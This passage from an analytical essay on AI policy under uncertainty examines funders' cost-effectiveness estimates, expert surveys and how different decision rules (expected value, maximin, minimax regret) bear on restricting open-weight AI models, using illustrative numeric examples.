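Karnofsky and Clifton both worry that they can't tell whether an action will help or harm. Karnofsky thinks the odds of helping are still slightly better than even and acts on that, whereas Clifton doubts that anyone is justified in claiming so. Learning how capable AI can become wouldn't settle this, because both are unsure whether actions help or harm even in a world where AI becomes extremely capable.

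### What funders calculate

Funders would seem the likeliest people to calculate expected values, but they publish few estimates for AI. One set appears in *My cost-effectiveness unit*, a post on LessWrong. Its unit, written 1x, is an improvement of 1% in the value of the future for every $5 billion spent. The post rates donations to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who champions AI safety:

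- His election would improve the future by 0.25%.
- An extra $1 million would raise his chance of winning by 6 percentage points.
- The donation is therefore worth 0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.015% per $1 million, or 75x.

By the same measure, a weak lower bound that Open Philanthropy used around 2020 for its least effective large grants against biological catastrophe is only 0.0025x. The two figures differ by a factor of 30,000. Everything else is multiplied by the 0.25%, which nobody can check.

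Doubt about whether a donation will help or harm can matter as much. Suppose it produces a benefit of 75x if it helps and an equal harm if it backfires. Its expected value is 15x if it has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of backfiring, but only 1.5x if the chances are 51% and 49%.

In the online discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, the grantmaker Claire Zabel says another reason such estimates are less useful for AI than for global health is that the field changes so fast that people have to keep revising them. Manifund, a funding platform, has published an analysis of AI safety YouTubers, but in April 2026 it was not preparing any more.

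### What funders do

Zabel works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The organisation committed $168 million to AI safety and related fields in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The head of this grantmaking gives shorter AI timelines as one reason for the increase. Another is that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than the same amount in two years.

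In practice, Coefficient Giving combines a forecast with a portfolio. Zabel leads a team there that plans for transformative AI to arrive within a few years. The other AI teams hedge across different dates, and the head of grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer. Coefficient Giving is also expanding its grants for global health and farm animals. It doesn't say what share of the money depends on the forecast being right.

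Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If AI levels off soon, such research may be less useful than hoped, but it is much less likely than a licensing law to do serious harm. The portfolio therefore contains fewer grants that could turn from helpful to harmful than a list of AI laws would contain such laws.

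The funder has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs the approval of one person besides the investigator, and one grant of $10 million took 12 days from the first conversation. If two people must both approve a grant, and each has an independent 20% chance of misjudging it, they will approve 4% of harmful grants and 64% of good ones. With four people, those figures fall to 0.16% and 41%. Quick approval therefore makes sense for grants that can at worst waste money, and less sense for those that could backfire.

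*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a related change at Coefficient Giving, which closed one of its open calls for proposals so staff could spend more time on strategy and on recruiting people to run new projects. EA Funds, a smaller funder, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that will make early, fast grants and tolerate failure. EA Funds expects a lot of money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it.

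Luke Muehlhauser, another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, was more hesitant when the organization was still called Open Philanthropy. He wrote in an online comment that whenever he investigated an AI-related project for its long-run effects, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good. So he ended up working almost entirely on building knowledge and a supply of talented people. In 2026 he and a colleague recommended $68 million for Epoch AI.

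Knowledge helps in either world if somebody acts on it. In the open-weight example at *p* = 0.3, a study that was right 80% of the time was worth 8 units, almost as much as RESILIENCE. But measuring AI can also speed up its development by attracting investors or showing developers what to improve. Before inviting proposals for such measurements in 2023, one of Muehlhauser's colleagues asked 47 senior people in the field whether the work would do net good. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way and one leaned negative. Asking others first is a practical check against the unilateralist's curse, although here the colleague who wanted to fund the work also chose whom to ask.

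### What expert surveys ask

Surveys of AI experts mostly ask what they believe or which measures they support, and much less often ask how they choose under uncertainty. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) investigates the sources of disagreement about the risk. For *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts in 2023 about 50 safety practices for AI companies, and all but one of the practices had majority support. That may be because the practices are robust, or because it is easy to support measures when a survey doesn't ask about trade-offs.

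In 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people about their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for getting through the arrival of transformative AI, and their feelings about funding 53 intermediate goals. It received 107 responses. A theory of victory describes how to succeed, but a government also needs to know what happens if the plan rests on the wrong forecast.

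The most useful question for a decision-maker comes from a survey of national security experts in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Respondents compared their estimate of the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe with the highest probability at which they would still push for American leadership in AI. For 61%, the estimate was at or above the limit. This is a break-even question, like asking whether *p* is above 0.2, the point where OPEN becomes worse than doing nothing. But one respondent's limit might be 1% and another's 30%, so the 61% may have given the same answer despite disagreeing about both the risk and the limit.

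*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into the danger that people use AI to seize power. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on takeover by AI itself, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. This split suggests forecasts influence where people would direct effort, whatever rule they would give if asked.

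Attendees who wrote memos for the summit broadly agreed that being ready for several futures matters more than predicting the right one. Commenters on the survey said that the guests came largely from one school of thought, and that people who expect AGI to be far away rarely become AI safety leaders. The sample is therefore poor evidence of how many strategists expect a capability ceiling.

### The same forecast with the opposite policy

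In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky guesses that most people who are terrified of overregulating AI simply see it as less transformative than he does. If AI is the next internet, he says, slowing it down looks like a mistake, because society can respond to problems as they appear. He would take that approach to almost every other technology.

In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, a 2025 interview, Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, puts the probability of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. But he considers most proposals for governing AI premature, because heavy regulation could lock in poor arrangements. He prefers layers of technical defence and private forms of governance.

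The table compares these strategists with those from earlier sections. A dash means that the work discussed gives no verdict on restricting open weights.

| Strategist | Method | Treatment of the ceiling | Restricting open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Robust policies without probabilities | Expect AI's power to stay limited | Against |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Base case, then hedging | One of three unknowns | Depends on the world. Release safe versions if AI is bounded, easy to copy and China is racing |
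| Karnofsky | Expected value with a small edge, and if-then commitments | Expects AI to be unlike other technologies | Only past a set level of dangerous capability |
| Bostrom | Expected value | Affects how many years of life AI can add | – |
| Forethought | Expected value through leverage | Compares dates for automating AI research | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | Argue from a forecast | Expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | –, but want an industry-wide pause |
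| Ball | Avoids locking in early rules | 80–90% for superintelligence within 20 years | –, but opposes heavy early regulation |
| Tokson | Maximin | A more than trivial risk is enough | –, but supported SB 1047 |
| Phillips-Robins | Expected value, plus a case in words for extreme risks | Rough probabilities | – |
| Acemoglu and Lensman, and Gans | Expected value with learning | Uncertain about harm more than capability | – |
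| Tan | Game theory | Assumes a race to AGI | – |
| Sarma and colleagues | Robustness to AGI's date | Compare early and late arrival | – |
| Frelinger and Mueller, and Jackson | Robustness and resilience | Plan for a range of outcomes | – |
| Chorev and Predd | Readiness for the hardest cases | Treat the path as unknowable | – |
| Predd and colleagues | Goals all camps can share | Left open | – |
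| Anthropic | If-then commitments | Precautions depend on tested capability | – |
| MIRI | An international halt, prepared in advance | Plans for dangerously capable AI | –, but wants to halt frontier development |
| Coefficient Giving | Forecasts combined with a portfolio | Expects AI sooner, but hedges | – |
| Muehlhauser | Case-by-case estimates, then knowledge and talent | Great uncertainty about the effects | – |
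| Clifton and DiGiovanni | No single probability for long-run effects | Learning it would not be enough | – |
| Bengio and colleagues | None, by design | A plateau and acceleration are both plausible | –, but note that nobody can recall the weights |

Only the first three reach a conclusion on open weights, and their conclusions differ. Much of the argument about which method is right has therefore never been tested on a specific law.

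### Whether anyone may use a credence about the ceiling

Lifland and colleagues publish probabilities for AI's progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor think policy shouldn't rest on such probabilities. This dispute changes the verdict on the open-weight rule less often than readers might expect from its prominence.

| Credence *p* | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | OPEN | RESILIENCE | RESTRICT |
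| 0.10 to 0.375 | RESILIENCE | RESILIENCE | RESTRICT |
| Above 0.375 | RESTRICT | RESILIENCE | RESTRICT |

An official with *p* = 0.5 and a colleague who rejects probabilities but minimises regret will both vote for RESTRICT. An official with *p* = 0.3 will agree with a colleague who uses maximin. The choice between minimising regret and maximin matters whatever the value of *p*.

OPEN is the exception. On these figures, only someone who thinks the unbounded world is unlikely can justify it, and neither of the rules that work without probabilities selects it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open release and reject the probabilities, so they have to dispute the payoffs, and they do. Suppose they are right that restrictions contain little and leave society brittle, so that RESTRICT yields −10 in the unbounded world while OPEN yields +5. OPEN's largest regret is then 5, compared with 10 for RESILIENCE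 and 40 for RESTRICT, so minimax regret selects OPEN. Their disagreement with supporters of a licence is more about what a licence would do than about *p*.

### Which mistake nobody can undo

Ball fears that a bad law will stay in force, while supporters of a licence fear that nobody can recall published weights. In the earlier two-period example, either problem can change the verdict at *p* = 0.3. At Ball's level of confidence, a permanent law isn't enough to reverse the verdict.

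Suppose *p* = 0.85, a licence adopted now can never be repealed, and one adopted at the midpoint works fully. Starting with RESTRICT yields −20 in the bounded world and 60 in the unbounded one, for an expected value of 48. Starting with RESILIENCE and then choosing the best policy yields 15 or 35, for an expected value of 32. RESTRICT has the higher expected value because being unable to repeal the licence does harm only in the bounded world, which this official considers unlikely.

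To reach Ball's conclusion, the official must also believe that an early law would work badly in the unbounded world. If legislators who don't yet understand superintelligence write a poor licence and can't replace it, the licence's value in that world might be well below 60. RESILIENCE becomes the better start once that value drops below about 41. Ball and a supporter of RESTRICT could therefore agree on *p* and on how hard the law would be to repeal. They should argue about how much better a later law would be.

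Karnofsky has a different objection to keeping options open. He considers option value a poor concept for government policy, because nobody knows who will be in power when the choice comes or what they will want. The two-period example assumed that the government would choose well at the midpoint. Suppose instead that there is a chance *e* that it picks exactly the wrong policy, RESTRICT in the bounded world or OPEN in the unbounded one. At *p* = 0.3, starting with RESILIENCE is then worth

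21 − 35*e*

Keeping RESILIENCE permanently is worth 10, so the freedom to choose later does harm if *e* is above about 31%. Contrary to the usual advice, someone who distrusts future governments that much should want a law that is hard to change.

### What counts as doing nothing

Two people who disagree about whether release or caution is the default need to settle that only if they compare policies by their worst cases. As the repeal example showed, changing the default changes the maximin choice but not how the policies rank by expected value or regret.

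An unclear baseline can also make a survey hard to interpret. On average, respondents to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* leaned slightly towards spending less on work to prevent AI takeover. A commenter suspected that some had assumed the whole field would grow, so they could favour more spending on every area, while others had assumed a fixed budget. The same person could give opposite answers under those two assumptions without changing any belief about AI.

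### Whose welfare, and how far ahead

Sullivan and Feldman judge success by the interests of the United States and its allies, and Bostrom's model counts only people alive today. In a foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power essential for India and the Global South. A country without leading AI companies may gain less from a licence, because it would depend on foreign firms. If RESTRICT is worth 25 instead of 60 to such a country in the unbounded world, it is better than RESILIENCE only when *p* is above 0.67. Two governments that use the same method and both put *p* at 0.5 would then choose different policies, and each would be right by its own standard.

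Looking further ahead raises the stakes, which earlier made RESTRICT attractive even at a low *p*. But it also makes the sign less certain. Karnofsky thinks odds of 60 to 40 become more reasonable as the intended impact gets smaller, and Wiblin had suggested them for effects over the next 20 to 50 years. For the whole future, Karnofsky puts the odds closer to even. Suppose RESTRICT does equal amounts of good or harm in the unbounded world, and the other figures stay the same:

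| What the official counts | Size of the effect | Odds that it is good | RESTRICT's expected value in the unbounded world | *p* at which it overtakes RESILIENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next few decades | 300 | 60 to 40 | 60 | 0.375 |
| The whole future, with the same confidence | 3,000 | 60 to 40 | 600 | 0.05 |
| The whole future, with less confidence | 3,000 | 51 to 49 | 60 | 0.375 |
| The whole future, at almost even odds | 3,000 | 50.1 to 49.9 | 6 | Never |

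The third row has ten times the stakes of the first but only a tenth of the edge over even odds, so the verdict is the same. Counting future generations favours RESTRICT only if confidence in the sign falls more slowly than the stakes rise. Nobody has measured either rate. Clifton would say that the fourth column shouldn't contain single numbers. An official who agrees with him but is responsible only for the next few decades can still use the first row.
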